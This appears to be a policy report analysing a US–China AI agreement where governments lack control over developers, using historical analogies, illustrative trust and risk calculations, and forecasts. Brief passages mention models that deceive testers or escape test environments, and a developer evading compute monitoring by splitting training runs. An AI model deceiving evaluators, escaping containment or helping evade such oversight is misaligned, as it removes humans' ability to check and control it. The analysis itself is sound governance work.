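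Over the next few years, it seemed less and less likely that the Chinese government was trying to stop the trade and failing. It suspended cooperation on drugs in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and resumed it after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In 2024 a House committee reported that China had given tax rebates to exporters of some fentanyl chemicals. China disputed American accounts of its role and pointed to American demand for drugs, which is a fair point but doesn't explain the rebates. In September 2024 China imposed controls on three precursors, more than two years after a UN commission had voted to control them.

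Trump then imposed a special tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 because of fentanyl and soon doubled it to 20 per cent. After he met Xi that October, he halved it, and China began to require licences for exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to North America. This fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues, since China did the most when it faced a penalty for inaction. Deaths had already fallen sharply before the tariff, to about 48,000 in 2024. Some researchers think that a shortage of fentanyl contributed and that Chinese action on precursors may have helped to cause the shortage, but wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone is another explanation.

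Chinese drug exports were persistently hard to measure. Seizures show only what customs officers found, an unknown share of the trade. Overdose deaths also depend on how many people use drugs and how often someone reaches them in time. Negotiators in Washington had no equivalent of the Gosan atmospheric monitoring station, so they could not tell whether Chinese exporters had sold more or less in a given year.

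Fentanyl is the closest of the three cases to open-weight AI. The sellers are small, numerous and often anonymous, and their materials, like the models, have legitimate uses. They also switched to products the rules did not cover, as AI developers could if a ban applied only above a computing threshold. Even after China's well-drafted ban on fentanyl drugs as a class, some sellers turned to nitazenes, another family of strong opioids, which Beijing had to control separately in 2025.

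The drug trade is nonetheless easier to obstruct than the spread of AI models. Every dose has to be made, and chemicals have to cross a border in a container or parcel, so customs officers get many chances to intercept them. Someone who has downloaded a model needs no further shipments. But the two countries' interests may be better aligned on AI. Fentanyl kills few people in China, so Beijing had mainly diplomatic reasons to act, whereas it has security reasons of its own to restrain AI attack tools.

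### The 2015 pledge on stealing business secrets

In September 2015, Obama and Xi announced at the White House that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that stole business secrets to help its own companies compete. The pledge did not forbid ordinary espionage, such as the recent theft of about 21.5 million people's personal records from the US government's personnel office by hackers whom American officials linked to China.

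The promise was partly about the two governments' own conduct, because Chinese army units had done much of the hacking. In 2014 the United States had charged five officers of one such unit. The word "support" extended the promise to private people. Some Chinese hackers worked for contractors that served the state, and others hacked for money in their spare time. Because the promise covered only support given "knowingly", either government could deny breaking it by saying it had not known about the hacking.

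The victims and the security companies they hired could see the intrusions. These companies identify the group behind a break-in by recognizing its software, servers and working hours. In June 2016 the American firm FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye counted about 60 active intrusions a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016.

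FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge alone is unlikely to explain it. By then, another security firm had publicly identified one of the army's hacking units, and the indictment had followed. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and prosecuting corruption, which gave officers less freedom to hack for private clients. In the summer of 2015, American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. The pledge probably formalised a change that was already under way and made it harder to reverse, though nobody can separate the causes with confidence.

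Some of the hacking continued. In October 2015, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that groups linked to China had tried to break into seven of its clients in the three weeks after the announcement, including one attempt the next day. Five of the clients were technology companies and two made drugs, so commercial theft was a plausible motive. But CrowdStrike stopped the intrusions before the hackers took anything, so it was still possible to argue that they had been after something the pledge allowed.

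In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, although he thought there were far fewer attacks than before. The next month, prosecutors charged two men who had worked for a Chinese company and, they said, with the state security ministry's Tianjin bureau. The men belonged to a group that had broken into firms that manage other companies' computers, which gave it access to many clients at once. Some of the fall that FireEye measured may therefore reflect a change of method, with more careful hackers attacking fewer targets and reaching more victims through each.

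Documents leaked in 2024 from another Chinese contractor, i-Soon, showed how far hacking had become a private business. American prosecutors later said that i-Soon sometimes hacked on the orders of Chinese security agencies and sometimes on its own initiative, then tried to sell the stolen data to dozens of police and state security bureaus. When an official buys secrets that a company stole unprompted, it is hard to say whether the government knowingly supported the theft, and if no official buys them, the government can truthfully deny involvement.

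An AI agreement would raise both difficulties. Victims would often detect an intrusion without knowing its purpose, and some of the people involved would be neither officials nor fully independent of the government.

The Chinese government had more control over the hackers it promised to restrain in 2015 than either government would have over the users of an open-weight model. The most active hackers included soldiers and paid contractors, so Xi could cut the number of attacks by order. Victims could also notice the hacking in their own networks, month by month. Releasing or retraining a dangerous model happens earlier, on the developer's or user's own computers, so there may be nothing to notice until an attack.

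### How a partner reads a breach

After each apparent breach, foreign officials had to revise their opinion of Beijing. A simple calculation shows how much a breach should change that opinion. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real government.

Suppose Washington is initially 70 per cent confident that Beijing sincerely intends to keep an agreement on AI developers. An insincere government would allow a breach in any given year with probability 0.9. A sincere government would suffer one with probability 0.1 if it had strong control over its developers and 0.5 if it had weak control.

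A breach then occurs. If Washington knows that Beijing's control is weak, the probability that Beijing was sincere but unlucky is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the probability that it was insincere and broke its word is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Washington's confidence in Beijing's sincerity therefore falls from 70 per cent to 0.35 / 0.62, or 56 per cent. If Beijing's control is strong, the sincere case has a probability of only 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and confidence falls to 21 per cent.

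| Washington's confidence that Beijing is sincere | Weak control | Strong control |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 70% | 70% |
| **After a year without a breach** | 92% | 95% |
| **After one breach** | 56% | 21% |
| **After a breach in each of two years** | 42% | 3% |

A sincere government with weak control over its firms keeps most of its partner's trust after one accidental breach. An insincere government can exploit this by persuading its partner that its own control is weak. It then loses 14 points of trust instead of 49 when it cheats once, so it has a reason to delay building the inspectorate or passing the law that would remove the excuse. After a second breach, Washington should think Beijing is probably insincere. That judgment may be wrong, since a sincere government with weak control has a one in four chance of breaches two years in a row.

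Washington can choose a column for each breach instead of one for all of China. If Alibaba released a forbidden model, the strong column would be a better guide, because Beijing had shown in the months before that it could influence Alibaba. The weak column would apply if an anonymous user retrained an old model. Chinese officials could sort American breaches the same way. After the order that took Fable 5 offline, they would probably put a release by a large American company in or near the strong column.

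A partner can learn more from a government's response to a breach than from the breach itself. Suppose a sincere government would visibly punish those responsible with probability 0.8, and an insincere one would do so for show with probability 0.3. Under weak control, a crackdown would then raise Washington's confidence from 56 to 78 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 27 per cent. In 2018, Beijing sent inspectors to more than a thousand companies within weeks of EIA's report, and emissions were back to their old level a year later. After the 2019 ban on fentanyl, Beijing took five years to control three chemicals that the trade had moved to. A foreign official who knew only these two responses would have good reason to trust Beijing more on ozone than on drugs.

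The calculation assumes that Washington notices every breach. That was a fair assumption for CFC-11, at least once scientists knew where to look, but it would be a poor one for copied software. A year in which Washington saw no breaches would raise its confidence in a partner with weak control over its firms from 70 to 92 per cent if it noticed every breach, but only to 72 per cent if it noticed one in five.

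## Agreement terms that still work when domestic control is weak

An agreement can reduce the danger from AI even if some of those it covers ignore it, as the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer even though some foam makers in China broke its rules. How much it achieves depends on who ignores it and how much harm they can do. For each class of actor, one can multiply its share of the total risk, the fraction of the class that the governments can reach, and the fraction of those within reach who comply. Adding the results gives a rough estimate of the share of the risk that the agreement removes.

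| Class of actor | Share of the risk | Within reach | Complies | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed forces** | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| **Closed developers** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| **Users of open models** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | | | 0.26 |

These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. With them, the agreement removes about a quarter of the risk. If new laws raised the governments' reach over closed developers from 0.5 to 0.9, that row would rise to 0.27 and the total to 0.38. Tripling their reach over users of open models, to 0.3, would add only 0.04 to the total.

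The ranking depends mostly on the shares of risk. Suppose open models caught up with closed ones, so that users of open models accounted for 0.7 of the risk and closed developers for 0.2. The improvement in reach over closed developers would then add about 0.05, and the improvement in reach over open-model users would add 0.07.

The total is probably too high, because it includes restraint that would have happened without the agreement. If armed forces would have complied at a rate of 0.8 without any promise, the promise adds 0.01, not 0.09. The rows also affect each other, because a developer that breaks the agreement by publishing its weights gives the model to people in the bottom row, almost none of whom the governments can reach.

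### Promises about the governments' own conduct

A government can keep a promise about its own soldiers and officials even if it cannot bind its AI developers. Such a promise does not give it control over those developers, however, and usually requires little. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on the Lima statement with an official dialogue on military uses of AI.

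In a dialogue, the two governments could seek a stronger commitment, such as a promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids in peacetime. Both would have to give up a weapon. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had already broken into American energy and water systems to prepare for a possible conflict. The promise could fail if a government hired contractors it could disown, or if it broke into a network without damaging it and called this ordinary espionage.

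Governments could also promise to buy AI only from developers that let official testers examine their models before release. This would partly make up for Washington's lack of a right to inspect models, since a company that refused would lose government contracts. Trump could do this without Congress, just as he ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models free of what he calls "woke" bias. The condition would reach further in China, where the state owns the largest banks and power companies.

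Under this term, a government may have to do without the best model. The term fails with companies that earn most of their money from private customers and developers that give their models away. Governments can also use their purchasing power against cautious developers, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic.

### Chips and large data centres

Apart from rules on their own agencies, governments have the best chance of enforcing rules on industries with only a few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with the goods that nuclear exporters control together. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules for frontier developers and that only certified countries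 be allowed to import advanced chips. Within a country, a company that refused oversight could not buy chips in bulk.

With such a rule, governments would know who can train a frontier model and would have a sanction they could use before the model existed. Washington would need a new law to limit what American companies buy at home.

Each side would also want to check how the other uses its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, based on one engineer's judgement of published work. Ansari considers several usable now, including cloud companies' billing records, measurements of a data centre's power use, and visits by inspectors. Software can also recognise AI training from its power and network use. The software was 95 per cent accurate in a test on ten kinds of model, but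 nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to hide its training.

A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known places. Its reply can't travel faster than light, so the time it takes to arrive limits how far the chip can be from each server. Ansari expects this method to be possible soon and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and run the servers for several years. It would help find smuggled chips.

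The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. They include on-chip counters that record how much computation a chip has done, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches built into the hardware. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide adoption. If chipmakers started in January 2027, these mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. He warns that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view, chip production may no longer be concentrated enough to impose them.

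An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely on declarations of large data centres, power readings and site visits. Washington, unlike Beijing, would need a new law or the operator's consent for the visits. A developer could evade the checks by splitting a training run among several cloud companies, so that each part fell below the reporting limit. Start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, though the largest models have more than a hundred times as many parameters.

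Off-switches also raise a political problem because whoever controlled them could shut down another country's AI. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to approve each use, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out this arrangement in detail.

Chips would be hard to include in a deal between Trump and Xi. Belfield's incentive works only if China can get advanced chips in return for controlling its developers, and Washington mostly withholds them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule on renting restricted chips, Global Times reported. After the summit, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

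China is also trying to make the chips itself. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the American controls have worked reasonably well so far, but argues that each new one gives China more reason to make its own chips and that the controls will stop working once it succeeds.

### Model-hosting sites

Most people who download an open-weight model get it from one of a few sites. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes requiring American hosting sites and cloud companies to verify that foreign open models have passed a US safety certification before offering them. China might adopt a similar system or accept the American one. This term would add an inspection for dangerous abilities before release, which neither government now requires of open models.

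To work in an agreement, the rule would have to cover each country's own models too, or Beijing would reasonably see it as a trade barrier. It would also have to apply only to models above a certain size, because Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, most of them small or slightly altered copies, and no laboratory could test them all. Even a delay of a few weeks for the largest models would lose developers customers and keep useful tools from universities and small firms.

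A rule at the hosting site would do nothing about existing copies, and a determined user could still get new models through a third country or file-sharing. It would mostly affect ordinary businesses, which want a supported product from a known source. In the estimate, the governments' reach over users of open models might rise from 0.1 to 0.2 or 0.3, but the newly reached users would be the least dangerous, so the rule would remove less risk than that increase implies.

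### Helping the other side to control its own people

If a government wants to enforce a rule but lacks the means, its partner can supply some of them. The United States did this for Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving about 30,000 nuclear warheads spread over several new countries. Some stores of uranium and plutonium had little more than a padlock and a guard whose pay was months late. Moscow wanted to prevent theft, but it had little money and no accurate inventory of the material.

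In December 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear and other weapons, under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Pentagon then spent about that much in a typical year, or roughly $8 billion over two decades. A separate US Energy Department programme paid for fences, cameras, radiation detectors and accounting systems at Russian sites.

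In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. By the early 2010s, the Pentagon's programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 long-range missiles. The $400 million was a small fraction of one per cent of the annual US defence budget.

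The programme also shows how such help fails. Critics in Congress complained that American money freed Russian money for new weapons. Russia kept Americans out of some of its most sensitive sites. In 2007 US government auditors found that the Energy Department had counted buildings as secure after only quick repairs, and that it still had no access to two sites with hundreds of tonnes of material. At the end of 2014, after invading Crimea, Russia refused most further help.

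Washington could give Beijing much less help with AI than it gave Russia with nuclear security. Russia was poor, and nobody was racing it to build better nuclear weapons. China can pay its own inspectors but might lack technique, and American officials would worry that sharing technique would help Chinese developers catch up. Trump said in September that he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

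The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied a similar problem in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which asks when nuclear powers share safety technology with rivals. One such technology is the electronic lock that stops anyone from using a warhead without a code. In the 1960s, American officials described the idea in public partly so that Moscow would copy it. In the 1990s, China asked for help with such locks and the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about warhead design. Ding argues that sharing depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech or a paper, but a complicated system requires engineers from both sides to work together for a long time, and they may give away secrets.

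The same distinction probably applies to AI. American officials could safely explain to He Lifeng's staff how a developer should keep logs that its agents can't alter, or why it should leave attack code out of the training data. Helping a Chinese company build these safeguards into a particular model would require access to the model, which the company would probably refuse even if Washington offered to help.

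### Shared testing methods

Bessent has proposed helping by sharing ways of testing models. This would meet part of the inspection requirement, because officials who can measure a model's hacking ability can decide whether a rule covers it. Common tests would also let both governments describe a dangerous model in the same terms, which they need for the incident channel.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither government has given any one body clear responsibility for this work. The latest version of China's non-binding framework on AI risks covers models that deceive their testers, escape from test environments or improve themselves. But Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, notes that the framework gives outside evaluators no enforceable right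 to continuing access during training. Better tests would not give evaluators that right in either country.

Researchers can start without either government's permission. In March 2026, members of the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital.

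Sharing a good test of hacking ability is risky because the test can also be used to train a model to hack. Testers could share their scoring rules and general design while keeping the tasks secret, but each side would then have to trust the other's results.

Tests can also mislead. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that researchers don't yet know how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that small changes to a question can greatly alter the result. Britain's AISI has said that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe. If both governments treated a pass as proof of safety, a shared test could give them the same false confidence.

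### Joint defence against misuse

People who misuse open models from beyond either government's reach still need victims, materials and money, and the two governments can make these harder to get. This reduces the harm that uncontrolled people can do, so it is the only term here whose value doesn't fall when domestic control is weak, though it does not strengthen that control.

Someone who used an AI model to design a dangerous virus would probably have to order the DNA from one of relatively few specialist firms. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Washington and Beijing might first agree to screen synthetic DNA or to set safeguards for models. Several large American and Chinese manufacturers already check orders voluntarily against lists of dangerous sequences, and a common rule would cover their competitors too. Screening would take the firms some time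 and money, and the rule would fail if a buyer split an order among several firms or made the DNA on a machine in their own laboratory.

For hacking, the governments could warn each other's power companies and hospitals about software flaws that open models have learned to exploit. But hackers could use a list of unrepaired flaws to choose targets. Since 2021, Chinese law has required technology companies to report newly found flaws to the government within 48 hours, and American researchers suspect that state hackers use the reports. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. Sharing only the repairs is safer, but GLM-5.3 has used Firefox repairs to develop attacks before users received the repairs, so both sides would have to install them quickly.

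Police cooperation requires less trust. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries' work against telephone and online fraud had produced results. Officials could extend that work to people who use ARTEX or similar tools for extortion. Each government would have to arrest people for attacks on foreigners, and would probably refuse if the attackers worked for its own intelligence services.

### Domestic rules first, or an agreement first?

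Most of these terms would work better if Washington and Beijing had already passed domestic rules. People who want such rules disagree about whether to pass them before negotiating or to negotiate first and let the agreement create pressure to pass them.

Ball would start with domestic rules. He sees no path at present to a global system for governing AI, given the rivalry between the two countries, but expects narrow opportunities for cooperation later. He argues that the United States will be better able to seize them if it already has rules that demonstrably work and that other countries can copy. In his design, private bodies licensed by the government audit developers, and companies that join voluntarily receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He thinks private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments can.

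Ball advised the White House for much of 2025 and joined OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). His plan predates both jobs. It has a weakness in this scenario because the reckless Californian company could decline to join.

Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons for an international agreement. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance probably requires several governments. Harm from AI crosses borders. And without an agreement, each government has a reason to neglect safety to keep up with the others. The third reason is the strongest, because a Chinese promise could ease Clayton's fear of losing the American lead.

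Asia Society worries that the two governments are trying to set limits without the officials and institutions to carry them out, and wants them to build this capacity at home and between the two countries at the same time. After the Geneva talks of May 2024, a Project Syndicate commentary attributed the two sides' bland statements to their different approaches to governing AI at home. If that is right, an agreement signed before this capacity exists will be vague, because neither government will know what it can enforce.

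Earlier agreements give some support to both views. China's ban on fentanyl-type drugs took effect five months after Xi promised it to Trump, so in that case the agreement produced the domestic rule.

The United States has been slower. In April 1997 it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliged it to make private chemical companies declare certain activities and admit international inspectors. Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department published the regulations at the end of 1999. For about three years, the United States was in breach because it could not make its companies comply, and other members complained that their firms were being inspected while American firms were not. The treaty did create pressure for a law, but a three-year delay would be very long for AI, given that open models matched closed ones within four to seven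 months for most of 2026.

The best order may therefore differ between the two capitals. A promise by Xi can set the ministries to work at once, but a promise by Trump would have to wait for Congress, where members who oppose him or distrust China could block it. The agreement could bring its rules for developers into force only when both countries had passed laws to enforce them. That would prevent a repeat of 1997, though the rules might never take effect. The two governments could still begin at once with the promises about their own armed forces, the police work and the exchange of test methods, none of which has to wait for Congress.

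## How likely the scenario is, and what would show it

One objection to the whole scenario is that two leaders would rarely agree on AI before their governments control the developers. A president who worried enough about AI to make promises to Xi would also want a law to restrain American companies. A president who worried mainly about China would want neither the promises nor the law, because either might cause the United States to lose its lead. Cooperation would then rarely occur without control, and the lower left cell of the grid would be almost empty.

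### Why leaders might agree without control

Leaders can agree most easily on principles that place no burden on their companies. A company has little reason to lobby against a statement that officials can't enforce against it, so a president can announce a diplomatic success without a domestic fight. A government with firm control over its developers has to be more careful about what it agrees to, because its partner will expect results.

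The American side seems to have thought this way after Shenzhen. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, insisted that American companies must keep their lead. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A statement of principles would meet that condition, but a rule strict enough to keep flagship products off the market could easily violate it.

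Another explanation is that in the United States, the president makes agreements while Congress passes laws. This explanation works less well for China, where the same few leaders decide both.

Rivalry may also strengthen governments' control over AI developers. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035, in which 53 per cent thought a US–China conflict would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, perhaps because both governments would guard their advances more closely. Concentration does not guarantee that developers will obey their governments, but a government that wants to keep its country's models from a rival has to control the companies that own them. Better relations could remove that reason for control.

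Simulation games provide weak evidence that governments could agree on AI principles but be unable to bind their developers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies. International agreements kept emerging, as did doubts about their robustness and difficulties in aligning corporate with national interests. But the game gives companies their own players, which builds in the gap between them and governments. The lessons also come from three facilitators' reflections, with no count of how often each outcome occurred.

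The objection is much stronger against demanding agreements. If Trump promised Xi that no American company would release a model able to break into power grids, the companies would stand to lose from the promise and would fight it. A president able to overcome them could probably also get a law passed. The scenario is therefore most plausible while the principles are vague. If leaders made them specific, each government would have to gain control over its developers or risk breaking its word.

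### How much the connection matters

The chance of the scenario is

*P*(cooperation and weak control) = *P*(cooperation) × *P*(weak control, given cooperation).

Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation has a 40 per cent chance and weak control a 60 per cent chance. If the two are unrelated, the scenario has a 24 per cent chance. If the objection is right and cooperation lowers the chance of weak control to 40 per cent, the scenario's chance falls to 16 per cent. If agreements that require little are the most likely kind, and cooperation raises the chance of weak control to 80 per cent, it rises to 32 per cent.

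| World | Unrelated | Cooperation goes with control | Cooperation goes with weak control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation with control** | 16% | 24% | 8% |
| **Cooperation without control (the scenario)** | 24% | 16% | 32% |
| **Rivalry with control** | 24% | 16% | 32% |
| **Rivalry without control** | 36% | 44% | 28% |

The overall chances of cooperation and weak control are the same in the middle and last columns of figures, but the scenario is one of the two least likely worlds in the middle column and one of the two most likely in the last. Given only those two chances, the scenario's probability could be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent. It also depends on how often leaders who cooperate control their companies.

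### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts on these subjects come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. The figures below include some from its question collection *Forecasting AI Futures* and from *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*.

| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029** | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
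| **Both sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030** | October 2025 | 26 | 26% |
| **Both are party to such a treaty by 2030** | October 2025 | 22 | 16% |
| **A new international AI safety body includes at least three G7 countries before 2029** | July 2026 | 86 | 35% |
| **The US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029** | June 2026 | 111 | 23% |
| **The US passes a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030** | June 2026 | 59 | 85% |

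Forecasters became somewhat more pessimistic about a treaty. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, the chance of this happening by 2030 fell from 20 per cent in October 2024 to 16 per cent a year later. In Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, the chance that both countries would sign such a treaty by 2030 fell from 35 per cent in January 2025 to 26 per cent that October. The groups of forecasters were small, so a few people changing their minds could have caused much of the fall.

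The closest thing to a published forecast of this scenario may be the gap between the chance that both countries sign a treaty and the chance that both become party to one. In October 2025, forecasters put these chances at 26 and 16 per cent by 2030, and at 40 and 25 per cent by 2035. They may have expected leaders to sign something that their countries would then fail to ratify, which was Putnam's main example of involuntary defection. But the two groups of forecasters may have contained different people, and a treaty failing in the Senate is a different problem from companies ignoring it.

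Forecasts about domestic control are harder to use. Metaculus' 85 per cent forecast for a cybersecurity law suggests that some binding rule is likely, but a law to protect models from theft would not let an agency block a dangerous release. A government takeover of a company goes well beyond the control that an agreement would need. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave this a 20 per cent chance in October 2025, and the estimate had risen slightly by the following June. None of these questions concerns binding Chinese rules.

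*USG Role in Advanced AI Development* reports a more detailed exercise, in which six forecasters and five subject experts estimated an overall 34 per cent chance that a project led by the US government will build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. A government-led consortium accounted for 14 of those 34 points, and legal compulsion of a private company for only 3. The participants were very unsure, with an average range of 11 to 61 per cent, but they thought Washington was more likely to gain control by joining with companies than by giving them orders.

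More than 80 per cent of CFR's experts expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. They thought a binding agreement would most likely come from a deal between Washington and Beijing, which CFR considers unlikely. The 5 per cent figure is limited evidence that control is weak, because a regulator that lags behind the technology can still force a company to withdraw a product.

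No published forecast appears to cover cooperation and domestic control together. Multiplying the 9 per cent chance of an agreement by the 77 per cent chance of no government takeover gives about 7 per cent, but that figure would be misleading. That agreement would limit AI development, which is much more demanding than the cooperation in this scenario. Multiplying also assumes that the two outcomes are unrelated, which is the point in dispute. Most of the forecasts were made before the incident channel, the Shenzhen meeting and the November elections.

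Forecasting sites could ask how likely it is that a federal agency will have the power to block an AI model by 2029, first if the two governments publish a joint text on AI and then if they do not. Metaculus has already run conditional questions, including one that paired a US–China AI treaty with a ban or forced sale of TikTok.

### Where the world stood in early December 2026

Washington and Beijing had reached the minimum for cooperation by the end of 2026, since their leaders had met three times that year, started a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel. But the arrangement was thin. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nothing was signed at the first meeting. Days after the September summit, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) that Trump had turned against further joint work.

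On 20 November Trump changed course and announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, though WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of them. By then, technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had shown that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Announcing the guardrails may have been an easy way to answer these worries without regulating anyone, though the timing doesn't prove it.

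The argument that the scenario had arrived rests on these weak promises and on the gaps in both governments' control, especially over open-weight models.

The newest evidence from Washington supports the same conclusion. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord and set dates for some of its promises. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The dates make compliance easier to check, but Reuters reported no penalty for missing them.

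The main evidence against this reading comes from China, where several large companies weakened or withheld models before any rule required them to. If officials finish and use the export controls, China will control its large developers while the United States does not. The grid does not include this mixed case.

The American evidence is also ambiguous, since the order against Fable 5 suggests that Washington has more control than it uses. Taken literally, "cannot" arguably excludes a government that chooses not to act, though Beijing would face the same dangerous product either way.

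Cooperation may also be too shallow for the scenario's main problem to appear. Neither president has publicly promised the other anything specific about what companies may release, so no company can yet break such a promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how even the military understanding would work.

Read loosely, the scenario describes early December 2026 better than any other cell of the grid. It fits open-weight models in both countries. It also fits large American companies, though mostly because their government has chosen not to bind them, and it fits large Chinese companies badly. The nearest alternative is probably rivalry without control. Cooperation depends heavily on Trump, whose public position changed at least twice in the autumn, while weak control has causes that would outlast him.

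### Signs that the scenario is ending or deepening

A useful indicator has a threshold that people can check and that an announcement alone can't meet. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026), a question on another forecasting site, has such a threshold. Under its criteria, near-identical statements count as a joint text only if both governments publish them within 24 hours, and vague promises to work towards safety don't count. The two September texts came close to meeting the criteria on form but would have failed those on content. Nobody had traded on the question, so its price is not evidence of the odds.

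| Sign | Threshold | Neighbouring world |
|---|---|---|
| **A joint text after the December G20 meeting** | Both governments publish the same words within a day, and the words commit them to pass laws for developers | Cooperation with control |
| **A penalty behind the White House Accord** | The government publicly penalises a signatory that misses a date or ignores its auditor | Cooperation with control, if talks continue |
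| **A federal power to block a release** | A law in force lets an agency stop sales to Americans as well as foreigners, without the company's consent | Cooperation with control, or rivalry with control if Congress exempts companies to keep ahead of China |
| **Final Chinese export rules** | Officials refuse or delay the release of a named model, including its weights | Cooperation with control, or rivalry with control if Beijing uses the refusal as leverage |
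| **A halt to leading open releases** | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all withhold the weights of their best models for a year | The same two worlds, depending on the reason |
| **First use of the incident channel** | One government warns of an incident at its own company before the victim or the press reveals it | Cooperation with control |
| **A breach blamed on a private actor** | One government says a company or user broke a promise, and the other retaliates anyway | Rivalry without control |
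| **A lapse in the talks** | Twelve months pass without an official round | Rivalry without control, unless either government has meanwhile gained control |

The earliest sign would come from the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (*US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit*, 2026). American officials have cut back the agenda, and in July *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who saw the summit largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. A shared sentence about human control of military AI would not meet the threshold, because it would concern armed forces. A joint promise about developers with no commitment to pass laws would take the two countries further into the scenario, since private companies could then break the promise.

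Two of the eight signs could appear without outsiders seeing them. The governments might use the incident channel secretly, so a year with no reported use doesn't show that it has failed. Chinese officials could stop a release with a phone call, as they may already have done, and the company would present the decision as its own. An American law would be the clearest sign because the bill would be public from the day it was introduced.

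How to interpret a breach also depends on how the other government responds. If Beijing accepted an American explanation that a company had acted alone, and the two governments then worked to prevent a repeat, the scenario would have survived its hardest test. Retaliation would end the cooperation and leave control over developers as weak as before. A breach could also push Congress or the Chinese ministries to act, which might lead to more control a year later.

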